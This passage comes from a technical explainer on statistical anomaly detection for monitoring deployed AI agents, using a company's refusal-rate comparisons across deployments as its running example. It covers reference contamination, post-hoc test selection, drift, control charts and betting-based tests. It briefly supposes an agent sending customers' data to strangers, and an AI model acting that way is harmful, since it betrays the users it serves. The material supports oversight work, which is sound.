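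If two standardised features have a true correlation of 0.8, a subject one standard deviation above the mean on one feature and one below it on the other has a squared distance of 2/(1 − 0.8), or 10. With ten references, nearly one sample in five gives an estimated correlation of at least 0.9. An estimate of exactly 0.9 doubles the squared distance to 20. Shrinkage with λ = 0.2 lowers that estimate to 0.72 and the squared distance to 7.1, which removes the exaggeration but makes the subject look less unusual than it is. With λ = 1, which ignores the correlation altogether, the squared distance would be 2.

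The F-distribution doesn't apply after shrinkage, so the tester needs split conformal testing or the between-subjects design, and the floor of 1/(n + 1) applies again.

### Abnormal subjects in the reference set

Abnormal references usually make a test miss anomalies. Suppose two of the company's 39 reference deployments have the same undiscovered fault as the suspect and refuse even more requests. The suspect's rank p-value is then at least 3/40, or 0.075, so the company can't flag it at α = 5%. A larger reference set with the same proportion of faulty deployments doesn't help, because the test can't flag the suspect whenever a share α or more of the references are abnormal and score at least as high as it does.

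A single anomalous reference can also weaken a parametric test. If the deployment that refused 12% of requests in the five-reference example had refused 20%, the mean would rise to 11.6%, the standard deviation to 4.8 points, and the suspect's p-value from 0.013 to 0.23.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out when abnormal references lower the false-alarm rate and when they raise it. With n₀ normal and n₁ abnormal references, the rate is at most

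α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − F)

where F is the average share of abnormal references that score no higher than the threshold. If the detector is reasonably good, most abnormal references score above the threshold, F is small and the rate falls below α.

The false-alarm rate can exceed α if the abnormal references have unusually low scores. Suppose ten of the company's 39 reference deployments have a fault that stops them refusing anything, and the company is looking for high refusal rates. These ten will never outscore a normal suspect, so the suspect is effectively ranked against only the other 29. It has a 2 in 30 chance of ranking first or second, so the false-alarm rate is 6.7% instead of 5%. This matches the formula with F = 1.

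#### Cleaning the reference set

Deleting the strangest references before testing makes false alarms more likely, because some of those references will be normal subjects with high scores. If all 39 references are normal and the company deletes the two highest-scoring ones, it will flag any suspect that outscores the remaining 37. A normal suspect will do so whenever it ranks in the top three of all 40 subjects (itself and the 39 original references), which happens 7.5% of the time.

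Bashari and colleagues suggest a method called Label-Trim, in which a person checks the m highest-scoring references and removes only those that are abnormal. The tester then calculates the p-value as usual from the rest. They tested the method on six image datasets in which photographs from one collection were normal and pictures from another source, such as handwritten digits, were abnormal. The table gives averages for an α of 1% when 5% of the references were abnormal. The last column shows how many anomalies each method caught relative to using the references unchanged.

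| Treatment of the reference set | False-alarm rate | Relative number of anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Use it unchanged | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Delete the highest-scoring 5% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Check the top 50, delete the abnormal ones (Label-Trim) | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Check 50 at random, keep only the normal ones | 0% | 0 |
| Delete every abnormal reference | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting the highest scores caught the most anomalies, but only by allowing more than three times as many false alarms as intended. Label-Trim performed almost as well as a perfectly clean reference set, which a tester could normally get only by checking every reference. Checking 50 randomly chosen references was useless because 50 clean references can't give a p-value below 1/51, or about 2%. A large set with a few abnormal members was therefore more useful than a small clean one.

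The proof behind Label-Trim is less helpful for small sets. It requires m to be at most α(n + 1), and it allows the false-alarm rate to exceed α by up to 1/(n₀ + 1). At α = 5%, the company could check only two of its 39 deployments, and the guaranteed limit on the false-alarm rate would be about 7.5%. With so few references, auditing all of them would be more sensible, for example by reading some sessions from each and checking its instructions. The auditors need evidence of an actual fault before removing a deployment, because removing one just for its high refusal rate would be the same mistake as deleting the highest scores.

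#### Contaminated benchmark results

Benchmark results have a similar problem, because a language model may have seen some of the questions in training. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether the data used to fit the model of normal behaviour already include results affected in this way. They gave 18 language models questions on coding, mathematics and other specialist subjects. For questions with correct answers, they fitted a two-parameter item response model to the results. For open-ended questions, they used a reward model to score the responses, then fitted the resulting comparisons between language models on the same ability scale.

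The anomaly score for a question with a correct answer was (y − p)/√(p(1 − p)), where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the fitted probability of success. The score is large when a weak model solves a hard question. To imitate leaked questions, Li and colleagues marked some of the weak models' wrong answers to hard questions as correct. For open-ended responses, they raised some of the lowest reward scores. They altered between 0.5% and 5% of the results, then compared a detector fitted to the original results with one fitted to the altered results.

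The detector fitted to clean results had an AUROC above 0.995 for the altered answers and between 0.93 and 0.98 for the altered reward scores. The detector fitted to contaminated results was weaker in every subject and at every rate, though still better than chance. Including altered results in the fit makes them look more probable, which lowers their anomaly scores. Suppose 18 equally able models all fail a question, and the fitted probability of success is 1%. If one answer is changed to correct, its anomaly score is about 10. If the tester then refits with that answer included and the probability rises to 1 in 18, the score drops to about 4.

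Even the clean detector would have raised many false alarms in some cases. Li and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the threshold varies. It was between 0.80 and 0.99 for altered answers but as low as 0.28 for altered reward scores.

The experiment probably overstates the advantage of a clean fit. The clean fit used the same answers before Li and colleagues altered them, so it already included those models' failures on those questions. A tester screening a new model wouldn't have that information. The original results may not be clean either. In the unaltered answers, GPT-4.1 correctly continued a number sequence that the fit gave it a 4% chance of solving. Li and colleagues think GPT-4.1 could plausibly have been exposed to the puzzle earlier, but acknowledge that it could also have guessed, since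 the question was multiple choice. They recommend keeping old, checked results as a reference for new ones.

### More sessions or more deployments

Collecting more sessions from existing deployments is usually easier than finding more deployments, and the extra sessions help when chance variation within each deployment is large. In the invented example, normal deployments' underlying refusal rates have a standard deviation of 4 points. Suppose the suspect's true rate is 20%, or 2.5 standard deviations above average. With 39 references and α = 5%, Crawford and Howell's test would detect the anomaly roughly 36% of the time with 20 sessions per deployment, 77% with 200 and 99% with 2,000.

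Extra sessions from the same deployments add little information about how much deployments differ from each other. With 200 sessions from each of 39 deployments, the reference average has a standard error of 0.73 points. Collecting ten times as many sessions from each, or 78,000 in total, reduces this to 0.65 points. Doubling the number of deployments instead reduces it to 0.51 points with only 15,600 sessions. With 39 deployments, the smallest possible rank p-value is 1/40 however many sessions the tester collects, and the beta distribution of the false-alarm rate is just as wide. Extra sessions also don't allow the tester to use more features than there are deployments, because the covariance matrix describes differences between deployments.

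The company could try to add references by running its own copies of the agent. Forty copies of one client's set-up would show how much results vary by chance, but not how much they vary between clients. To be useful as references, the copies would need instructions, tools and users that vary as much as those in real deployments. If the company can't arrange that, it can still compare the suspect's current behaviour with its past behaviour.

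## What happens when the test is chosen after seeing the data?

The suspect deployment's p-value of 0.10 is too small if the company picked that deployment for its high refusal rate. Choosing the score, feature, time window, direction or threshold after looking at the data has a similar effect.

The table covers the case where all 40 deployments are normal and the company ranks them with α = 5% but makes one choice after seeing the data.

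| Choice | Example | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | Test whichever deployment refuses the most requests | 100% |
| Score | Try 20 independent scores and report the most extreme | 64% |
| Feature | Look at refusals on ten independent topics and report the worst | 40% |
| Time window | Look at 12 independent months and report the worst | 46% |
| Direction | Test for a high rate if the rate is above average, and for a low one otherwise | 10% |
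| Threshold | Raise α to 10% if the p-value is above 5% | 10% |

These errors compound, so a tester who tries 20 independent scores and accepts an extreme result in either direction will flag 88% of normal deployments. In practice, the rates from trying several scores, topics or months would be lower, because measurements of the same deployment are usually correlated.

### Picking the strangest deployment

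Even if all 40 deployments are normal, one of them will have the highest refusal rate. Its rank p-value is 1/40, or 0.025, so a company that always tests the top deployment will always flag it.

The company should instead compare its highest refusal rate with the highest rate expected among 40 normal deployments. If refusal rates among normal deployments follow a bell curve with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the highest of 40 is about 20% on average. Only 1.3% of normal deployments refuse 20% or more of requests, but there is a 41% chance that at least one in a group of 40 does. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the company should flag its top deployment only if it refuses more than 23.6% of requests.

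That threshold depends on the far tail of an assumed distribution, and 40 deployments provide very little evidence about that tail. Ranking the deployments can't replace the assumption, because one of them will rank highest whether or not any are abnormal. To judge by ranks alone, the company would need another 760 normal deployments, in 19 groups of 40, so that it could compare the highest rate among its original 40 with the highest rate in each group.

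Testing the same deployment again on next month's sessions can show that its high rate wasn't a fluke, but not that the rate is abnormal. If a bank's agent had the highest refusal rate in March because bank customers often ask for things it must decline, its rate will probably be high in April too. With 200 sessions a month and the spread assumed earlier, a normal deployment that ranked first in March would rank in the top two in April about half the time.

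### Trying several scores

Alve simulated this problem with 40 participants whose sensor data had no connection with their health. The analyst picked the best of several prediction methods and then tested it by shuffling the health labels. With eight methods to choose from, the test gave false positives in 24% of simulations if the analyst kept the chosen method for every shuffle, but in only 4% if the analyst chose again after each shuffle. With one method, the two procedures are identical, and the rate was 6.7%. Each rate comes from at most 30 simulations, so the rates are imprecise.

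The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of scores. With 20 scores, the company would flag the suspect only if one of its p-values was at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Each score then has at most a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, even if the scores are correlated.

But a rank p-value can't be as small as 0.0025 with fewer than 399 references, so the company could never flag anything with its 39. Crawford and Howell's test could still reach 0.0025, but only if the suspect were about 3.0 standard deviations above the reference average on one of the scores, compared with 1.7 for a single planned score. That p-value again depends on the tail of an assumed distribution.

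#### Repeating the search for every deployment

A maximum-statistic permutation test avoids this difficulty by giving every deployment the same number of chances to look strange:

1. Hold out one deployment and calculate the average and standard deviation of each of the 20 scores over the other 39.
2. Express the held-out deployment's scores as standard deviations above those averages, and keep the largest.
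3. Repeat this for all 40 deployments.
4. Rank the suspect's largest value among the 40 largest values.

Suppose the suspect's most extreme score is its average reply length, at 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores follow a normal curve, only 0.8% of normal deployments write replies that long. But about 15% of normal deployments would be that extreme on at least one of 20 independent scores. We would therefore expect about six of the other 39 to have a score at least as extreme as the suspect's, which gives a p-value of 7/40, or 0.175.

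The smallest possible p-value is still 1/40, so the company can flag a suspect without finding more references. The test also becomes less strict when scores overlap. If all 20 scores measured almost the same thing, the test would be barely stricter than one using a single score, whereas the Bonferroni correction would still require a p-value of 0.0025 or less.

Searching through independent scores reduces power. Suppose an abnormal deployment is three standard deviations above average on one score and ordinary on the other 19. A tester who knew the exact distribution of normal scores would catch it 91% of the time if they chose that score in advance, but only about 60% of the time if they searched all 20.

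Standardising the scores, as in step 2, is better than comparing ranks. Among 40 normal deployments, about 16 would rank first on at least one of 20 independent scores. If the test used only ranks, all 16 would tie.

The test is valid only if the tester can repeat the whole search. If an employee reads the suspect's transcripts, notices a lot of apologies and decides to count them, nobody can know what the employee would have noticed in another deployment. Alve warns that shuffling can't correct for choices analysts make while developing a method after seeing earlier results.

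Some choices are easy to overlook. Alve's analysis divided participants into training and testing groups balanced by health label. When Alve shuffled the labels but kept the original groups each time, the AUROCs averaged 0.471, which made the real result look better by comparison. Redrawing the groups after each shuffle raised the average to about 0.5, as expected for random labels.

### A search through the layers of a model

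A method can reintroduce a search unnoticed, as a test for benchmark contamination shows. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) trains probes to distinguish a benchmark's questions from similar ones that the language model didn't see in training. If the probes do better than the wording of the questions can explain, the model may have recognised the benchmark. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer needs its own probe, so picking a layer means searching over probes. Braun notes that an earlier method of this kind picked its layer on validation data without correcting for the search.

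One solution is to take the largest advantage over all the layers and recompute that maximum after every shuffle of the labels. Braun tried this on simulated data without contamination. The false-positive rate was 3% when the classifier used to account for wording had 96 features, but 99% when it had 1,200. Recomputing the maximum corrects for the number of layers searched, but not for a score that is biased for another reason.

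Braun therefore replaced the maximum with one weighted sum of the probes' accuracies. The weights are fixed in advance and add up to zero, so anything that raises accuracy equally in all layers cancels out. Because there is only one statistic, the tester doesn't need to correct for the number of layers.

However, the method compares this sum with a baseline, which the tester finds by searching through ways of splitting the reference questions. Braun's permutation test initially kept that baseline fixed. On models deliberately trained on benchmark questions, one of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075. Braun then recalculated the baseline with eight random splits and found it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled results did. Allowing for this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, so Braun reported no detection.

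A Bonferroni correction for the four tests would have given a p-value of 0.03 and would not have revealed the problem. The result was also doubtful because the low p-value came from a model that had seen the questions seven times, while the tests of a model that had seen them 50 times found nothing significant.

### Choosing among conformal detectors

A tester who uses conformal p-values can choose from many anomaly detectors, and may try several and keep the one that flags the most suspects. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, warn that this severely inflates false alarms. They prove that the tester can safely use the data to choose a detector if the selection rule does not depend on which subject is the suspect.

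The method requires some known abnormal cases. The tester fits every detector on the fitting set and pools the suspect with the calibration subjects. The tester then compares the pool's median score on each detector with that of the known abnormal cases, and selects the detector with the largest gap. Swapping the suspect with a calibration subject doesn't change the pool, so it doesn't change the selection. A normal suspect is therefore still equally likely to have any rank in the pool. Choosing the detector that gives the suspect the smallest p-value would break this symmetry.

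The full method also uses the abnormal cases to improve the test. It calculates one p-value from the suspect's rank among normal subjects and another from its rank among abnormal ones, then divides the first by the second. It does the same for every calibration subject and ranks the suspect's ratio among theirs. The guarantee covers one suspect at a time. Liang and colleagues could not show that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure always controls the false discovery rate for the resulting p-values, although it worked well in their experiments. They offer a more complex procedure that is guaranteed to control it.

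*Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaDetect, a method that requires many suspects but no known abnormal cases. It trains a classifier to distinguish the fitting set from a mixture of calibration subjects and suspects. Abnormal subjects occur only in the mixture, so the classifier can learn what they look like. The training doesn't use information about which members of the mixture are suspects, so the p-values remain valid and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate.

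Testers can even choose the settings that flag the most subjects, provided they count the flags in a trial run. The trial run splits the fitting set again and treats every subject in the mixture as a suspect, so it doesn't favour the real suspects.

Marandon and colleagues tested AdaDetect on 1,000 test cases, 10% of them abnormal, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. On the Shuttle data, a version using random forests found 99% of the anomalies, compared with 45% for an isolation forest trained only on normal cases. On credit card fraud, the figures were 85% and 39%. On Musk, a dataset of chemical compounds, the random forest version found only 4%. The average false discovery rate never exceeded the target.

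This approach suits an operator who screens thousands of runs. It offers little to a company with one suspect deployment, because a classifier can't learn much about abnormality from a single case. It may also need a large calibration set. If the tester can't assume many detections, Marandon and colleagues recommend more than m/α calibration subjects for m suspects, which is over 10,000 in their experiment. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) extends the theory for such data-driven scores from average error rates to bounds that hold with high probability.

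### When the right direction is unknown

Detectors usually treat subjects farther from the reference set as more abnormal, but an abnormal subject can be closer to the average than most normal ones. For example, a broken agent that gives every customer the same bland reply might look very typical.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, studied this problem with three image datasets of ten categories each. They treated each category in turn as the anomaly and the other nine as normal. They used both raw pixels and compressed codes from a neural network trained on the normal images. The results are averages over three standard detectors. An AUROC below 0.5 means a detector usually rated anomalies as more normal than the normal images.

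| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | Categories with AUROC below 0.5 | Categories with AUROC close to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Codes | 0.23 | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10 | Codes | 0.79 | 50% | 3% |
| Imagenette (varied photographs) | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% |
| Imagenette | Codes | 0.84 | 50% | 33% |

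Ascárate and colleagues propose a diagnostic called leakage. For each image, they find the most similar images and calculate the share that belongs to other categories, then average this share over the dataset. If ten equally large categories were mixed at random, leakage would be about 0.9. High leakage means that the anomalies lie among the normal images.

The evidence is clearest for CIFAR-10, where about half the categories had AUROCs below 0.5 and few were close to it. Reversing the score would improve detection for those categories and worsen it for the rest, so a tester would need to know the anomaly in advance to choose the right direction. Many of the Imagenette AUROCs were near 0.5, so some of those below it could be due to chance.

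The six rows have either low or high leakage, so they provide little evidence about intermediate values. Because calculating leakage requires labelled examples of each category, it can show that a benchmark is unreliable but can't predict the direction of an unknown failure.

Liang and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations, and their method uses the known abnormal cases to decide whether to reverse the score. This should help if the new failure resembles the known ones. Without known abnormal cases, the tester can plan a two-sided test. With 39 references and α = 5%, the company would flag the highest and lowest deployments instead of the top two. This would reduce power modestly, from 91% to 85% for an abnormal deployment three standard deviations above average, if the tester knew the exact distribution of normal scores. A two-sided test still can't detect a subject that scores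 in the middle of the normal range.

### Holding data back

Testers can explore freely if they set aside some data for the final test, but the null hypothesis determines which data they need to set aside.

For an API endpoint, collecting new answers is enough to correct for choosing the test after seeing the data. The tester can try many prompts and scores on a first batch of answers, choose the most promising combination, and test it on a second batch from both the endpoint and the reference model. If the two systems behave identically, differences that appeared by chance in the first batch tend not to recur in the second. The main drawback is the extra queries. The same approach works for detecting a change within one deployment, if the tester sets aside sessions from both of the periods being compared for the second test.

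When comparing a suspect deployment with others, the tester must choose the score without looking at the suspect's data. Suppose the company notices in that data that the suspect writes unusually long replies. That trait may be harmless, but it will probably look extreme against any new set of reference deployments too. The company could instead develop its scores on 20 of the reference deployments and then compare the suspect with the other 19. The smallest possible p-value would then be 0.05.

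With a written plan, the company does not have to split the references. Before opening the suspect's data, it records the suspect, score, direction, time window and α, along with details such as which sessions to exclude. If it plans a single test, it can use all 39 references and the full α of 5%. It should also decide how often to test, because testing repeatedly over time is another form of search. But a plan covers only the failures that someone has thought of.

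### Reporting an exploratory finding

This disadvantage is serious, because people often discover unknown failures by reading transcripts and following up on something odd. An operator who ignored every surprise outside the plan would miss many of the failures that anomaly detection is supposed to find. If the transcripts show an agent sending customers' data to strangers, the operator should stop the agent without waiting for a statistical test.

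For less obvious cases, the report should explain what drew the company's attention to the suspect and list everything the company examined, including measures that looked normal. In the example with long replies, the company could say that it investigated the deployment after a complaint about speed and compared it with 39 others on 20 measures. It could then report that the replies were 2.4 standard deviations longer than average, and that six other deployments were at least as extreme on some measure. It should give the p-value for the whole search, 0.175, rather than the 0.008 for reply length alone. If nobody can reconstruct the search, it is better to describe the difference without a p-value.

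The report should also say what would confirm the finding. For example, Alve compares two versions of a permutation test on real activity data with only 23 shuffles, so it labels the comparison exploratory and calls for at least 999 shuffles to confirm it. If the company suspects that a recent change to the instructions caused the long replies, it could run the agent with the old and new instructions on fresh test prompts and compare the lengths.

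## What happens when normal behaviour changes?

A reference set describes how normal systems behaved when the tester collected it. If normal behaviour later changes (statisticians call this drift), the description goes out of date.

In the invented example, refusal rates could drift because a developer updates the underlying language model, the company gives its agents a new tool, or customers start asking for different things before Christmas. Agents with memory also change as they learn. The operator may not know about a change in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI scribes, which draft doctors' clinical notes, and reports that suppliers often update such products without announcing it. Doctors may change too, for example by trusting the drafts more and correcting them less.

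When normal behaviour drifts, a new normal subject no longer comes from the same distribution as the references, so exchangeability fails. Suppose normal subjects' scores follow a Gaussian distribution and the tester flags scores above a threshold. The table shows the actual false-alarm rate if normal subjects' scores rise after the tester sets the threshold.

| Intended rate | Rise of 0.5 standard deviations | Rise of 1 | Rise of 2 |
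|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 26% | 64% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 14% |

When normal scores rise, the false-alarm rate grows by a larger factor at stricter thresholds. A rise of one standard deviation multiplies a 5% rate by about five and a 0.1% rate by about 18.

A fall in normal scores does the opposite. If all scores drop by one standard deviation, a 5% threshold flags only 0.4% of normal subjects, but its power against subjects three standard deviations above the normal average drops from 91% to 64%. The operator may not notice this, since fewer flags look like good news. A larger calibration set from the old period doesn't help in either case.

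### Changes in one deployment and changes in all of them

Suppose a model update at the end of March raises every normal deployment's refusal rate by 5 percentage points. If the company compares April's rates with a threshold based on March's, it will flag about 30% of normal deployments instead of 5%. If it bases the threshold on the reference deployments' April rates, the false-alarm rate will return to 5%, because the update raised all the rates equally.

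This works only if the update affects normal deployments in the same way. If the developer updates deployments in stages, the company should compare the suspect deployment only with those that already have the new model. If the new model is stricter about financial questions, the company should compare a bank's deployment with those of other banks.

The company can also rank the deployments by how much they changed. Suppose the suspect's refusal rate rises from 10% in March to 22% in April, while the average of the others rises from 10% to 15%. The suspect's April rate is only about 1.5 standard deviations above the April average. Its rise of 12 points is 7 points more than the average rise. Comparing changes removes the stable differences between deployments, so the rises vary less than the April rates. With 200 sessions a month, and if the update affects all normal deployments equally,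 their rises have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. The suspect's rise is then 2.1 standard deviations above average.

Neither comparison can detect a fault that the update introduces everywhere. To detect one, the company has to compare the new version with the old one on the same prompts. Preferably, these would include some that the suspected fault shouldn't affect, like the questions about sweets in the study of simulated members of Congress.

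*Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (Ouerfelli, Arlot and colleagues, 2026) studies how to tell a local change from a shared one after an algorithm has detected a change. The method divides the measurements into two blocks and tests each one. In a water network, for instance, a change in the northern sensors alone suggests a leak there, while a change in both the northern and southern sensors suggests a burst main.

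Because the algorithm estimates the date of the change from the same data used for the test, an ordinary test at that date gives too many false alarms. One remedy is to hold back part of the data for the test. Another is to repeat the test for a grid of plausible dates around the estimate. Both need a reliable limit on how far the estimated date could be from the true one.

#### When the measuring instrument changes

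An apparent change in all deployments can also come from how the operator measures them. Many operators use a second language model, called a judge, to grade their system's answers. If the judge's developer updates the judge, grades can fall even though the system hasn't changed.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already graded. The current judge regrades one of these answers at regular intervals. The answers and the human grades never change, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human grades shifts, the judge must have changed.

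Li tested this on 60 simulated streams of 1,200 answers, in which the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after the first 300. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five new answers, the method detected the change in all 60 streams for general assistant answers and in 50 of 60 for summaries. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 answers, it detected the change in only four of 60 streams for each type of answer. The method never attributed this change to the system, but it was very unlikely to, because the new judge was mostly more lenient and the main monitor checked only for falling grades.

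A stricter grading prompt was a harder test, because it lowered most grades. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of assistant answers and in all 120 streams of summaries. In half of these streams, the system had also got worse. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge whenever both alarms go off close together, so an operator who gets this result should check the system again once the judge is fixed.

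### Control charts

A control chart tracks one measurement over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its usual range. Walter Shewhart developed the method for factories in the early twentieth century. The operator calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the measurement over a reference period, called the window, and sets two limits:

lower limit = μ − kσ

upper limit = μ + kσ

k is usually set to 3. If the suspect deployment's daily refusal rate averages 10% in the reference period with a standard deviation of 2 points, the limits are 4% and 16%, and a daily rate of 17% raises an alarm.

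A chart with k = 3 has a false-alarm rate of about 0.27% per measurement, or one in 370, if the measurements are independent and normally distributed and the window is long. That is about one false alarm a year for daily measurements and one every 15 days for hourly ones. Short windows give more false alarms because the mean and standard deviation are only estimates, as in Crawford and Howell's test. The rate is 0.31% with a window of 200 measurements and about 1.9% with a window of ten.

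The operator can fix the window, for example to the first 200 days, or move it forward so that it always covers the most recent 200. A fixed window suits a stable process, but if normal behaviour drifts, the limits become outdated and the alarms continue until someone resets the limits. With a moving window, the limits update automatically, but after a sudden change the window soon fills with data from after the change, and the alarms stop even if nobody has fixed the problem.

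#### Agents that learn from each other

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared the two windows on simulated agents with memory. Five agents, all using the language model GPT-4o mini, each started with the answers to a different share of 50 questions. Forty of the questions had permanent answers. The other ten stood for questions about things like the weather or stock prices, and their answers changed from time to time.

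At each step, every agent asked another agent five questions and could store the replies. Agents answered by looking up the three most relevant entries in their memory. Agents that favoured recent entries kept up fairly well with the changing answers. Agents that never replaced an answer they already had fell to about 20% accuracy on questions whose answers changed, which is roughly chance. An agent that kept behaving exactly as it did at the start would therefore do badly in this environment.

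To monitor the whole group, Helm and colleagues mapped the agents with the TDKPS method. They measured how far the group's positions at each time were from its positions at every other time, reduced these distances to one number per time point, and plotted that number on the control chart.

With a fixed window covering steps 100 to 300, the number gradually drifted below the lower limit and caused repeated false alarms. It stayed mostly within the limits when the window moved to cover the previous 200 steps. But a harmful change can become part of a moving baseline if it is gradual enough, and Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor has to trade tolerance of legitimate learning against sensitivity to harmful drift.

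Helm and colleagues fitted the map and the summary to all time points together, so each value on the chart depended partly on later data, which an operator monitoring live agents wouldn't have. They suggest using a reference period to fix the coordinates instead. The comparison of windows also covers only one simulated system. They ran 100 replications of other scenarios to measure how often the chart raised alarms, but to save money they replaced the language model with a simple rule that usually returned a stored answer or "I don't know". They found that a system using this rule evolved similarly to one with the language model.

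The false-alarm rate of 0.27% doesn't apply to these agents either. It depends on successive measurements being independent and following one distribution, and Helm and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't meet these conditions.

### Weighting the reference cases

A tester who knows how conditions have changed can adjust the conformal p-value by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble current ones. If the suspect has weight w₀, then

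p = (w₀ + weights of calibration cases scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (w₀ + weights of all calibration cases)

With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose 99 calibration runs of an agent include 79 short tasks and 20 long ones, which matches the usual mix of 80% and 20%. Long tasks tend to have higher anomaly scores. Customers then start requesting more long tasks, until these make up half of the total. Each long run in the calibration set should now count 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as much as before, and each short one 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as much.

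The suspect run is a long task, and four calibration runs, all of them long, score at least as high. The unweighted p-value is 5/100, or 0.05, so a test with α = 5% would flag the run. The weighted p-value is

(5 × 2.5) / (79 × 0.625 + 21 × 2.5) = 0.12

so the run is not especially unusual for the current mix of tasks.

This correction assumes covariate shift, meaning that only the mix of tasks has changed and scores for each type of task follow the same distribution as before. The tester also has to know the weights or estimate them accurately, which is easy for two types of task but hard when the inputs are whole conversations. If customers request something that never occurred in the calibration set, no weights can make up for the missing data.

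#### When the change is unknown

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for changes that the tester can't describe. The tester chooses weights for the reference cases before seeing the data, for instance by making each case count slightly less than the one after it. The weights don't have to match the true change, and a formula gives an upper limit on the damage the change can do.

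The limit depends on the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Let wᵢ, between 0 and 1, be the weight of calibration case i, and give the suspect a weight of 1. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distribution of case i and that of a normal subject now. If the cases are independent, the result of Barber and colleagues implies

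false-alarm rate ≤ α + 2 · Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

For example, suppose we have 99 calibration cases, one from each of the past 99 days, and dᵢ grows by 0.001 for each day we go back. With equal weights and α = 5%, the limit is 14.9%. If each case instead weighs 3% less than the next day's, the limit falls to 10.5%. These limits describe the worst case, so the actual rates may be much lower.

However, old cases then contribute less information, which raises the smallest possible p-value in this example from 0.01 to 0.031. If each day counted 5% less than the next, the minimum would be just over 0.05, and a test with α = 5% could never flag anything.

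If nothing has changed, every dᵢ is zero and the false-alarm rate is at most α, whatever fixed weights the tester chose. The covariate-shift method does not have this guarantee if the tester estimates the weights badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a version of the result that holds for any joint distribution of the data, and they also recommend giving recent cases more weight. The formula shows why recent data are better, but an operator cannot use it to calculate the actual false-alarm rate because nobody knows the distances dᵢ in practice.

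Barber and colleagues compared weighted and ordinary conformal prediction intervals on Australian electricity data. Both kinds were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. During a long stretch of drift, coverage fell far below 90% for the ordinary intervals but stayed close to 90% for the weighted ones.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

An operator who watches for drift will want to test again whenever new data arrive, but an ordinary test isn't designed for repeated use. If a tester runs a 5% test after each of ten equal batches, using all the data so far, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Li studied the common practice of rerunning a 5% test on a rolling window after every new observation. When nothing changed, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of assistant answers and 67% of the streams of summaries. A test based on betting raised one in about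 3%, using the same observations.

#### Evidence as winnings

The betting approach tests the null hypothesis by placing bets at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If a gambler gets rich at those odds, the hypothesis is probably false.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that the suspect deployment refuses at most 10% of requests. The tester starts with imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on refusals. If a session ends in a refusal, the wealth doubles, and otherwise it shrinks to 8/9 of its value. At a refusal rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the tester can't expect to gain anything. Here is what could happen in seven sessions:

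| Session | Refused? | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2.0 |
| 2 | No | 1.8 |
| 3 | Yes | 3.6 |
| 4 | Yes | 7.1 |
| 5 | Yes | 14.2 |
| 6 | No | 12.6 |
| 7 | Yes | 25.3 |

For a 5% test, the tester raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/0.05, or 20, which happens here in the seventh session. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester looks. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds because a gambler who stops on reaching 20 still has at most 1 on average. If the gambler reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the average would be more than 1.

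Each factor is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The wealth over time is a test martingale if every bet is exactly fair. The guarantee requires each session's chance of refusal to be at most 10% given everything that happened earlier, but the sessions don't have to be independent. It covers only the stated hypothesis, so a bank's agent with a normal refusal rate of 15% will eventually trigger an alarm. The operator therefore has to know what is normal for that deployment.

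The test's power depends on the choice of bet. These odds suit a true refusal rate of 20%, at which the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 70 sessions. At 16%, it takes about 250. If the true rate is 12%, the null hypothesis is false, but the wealth still tends to shrink because the bets are too large. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests that bet on one fixed alternative, and offers a version that learns the alternative from earlier observations. The bets stay fair as long as the tester places each one before seeing its outcome.

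#### A test for behavioural shifts in language models

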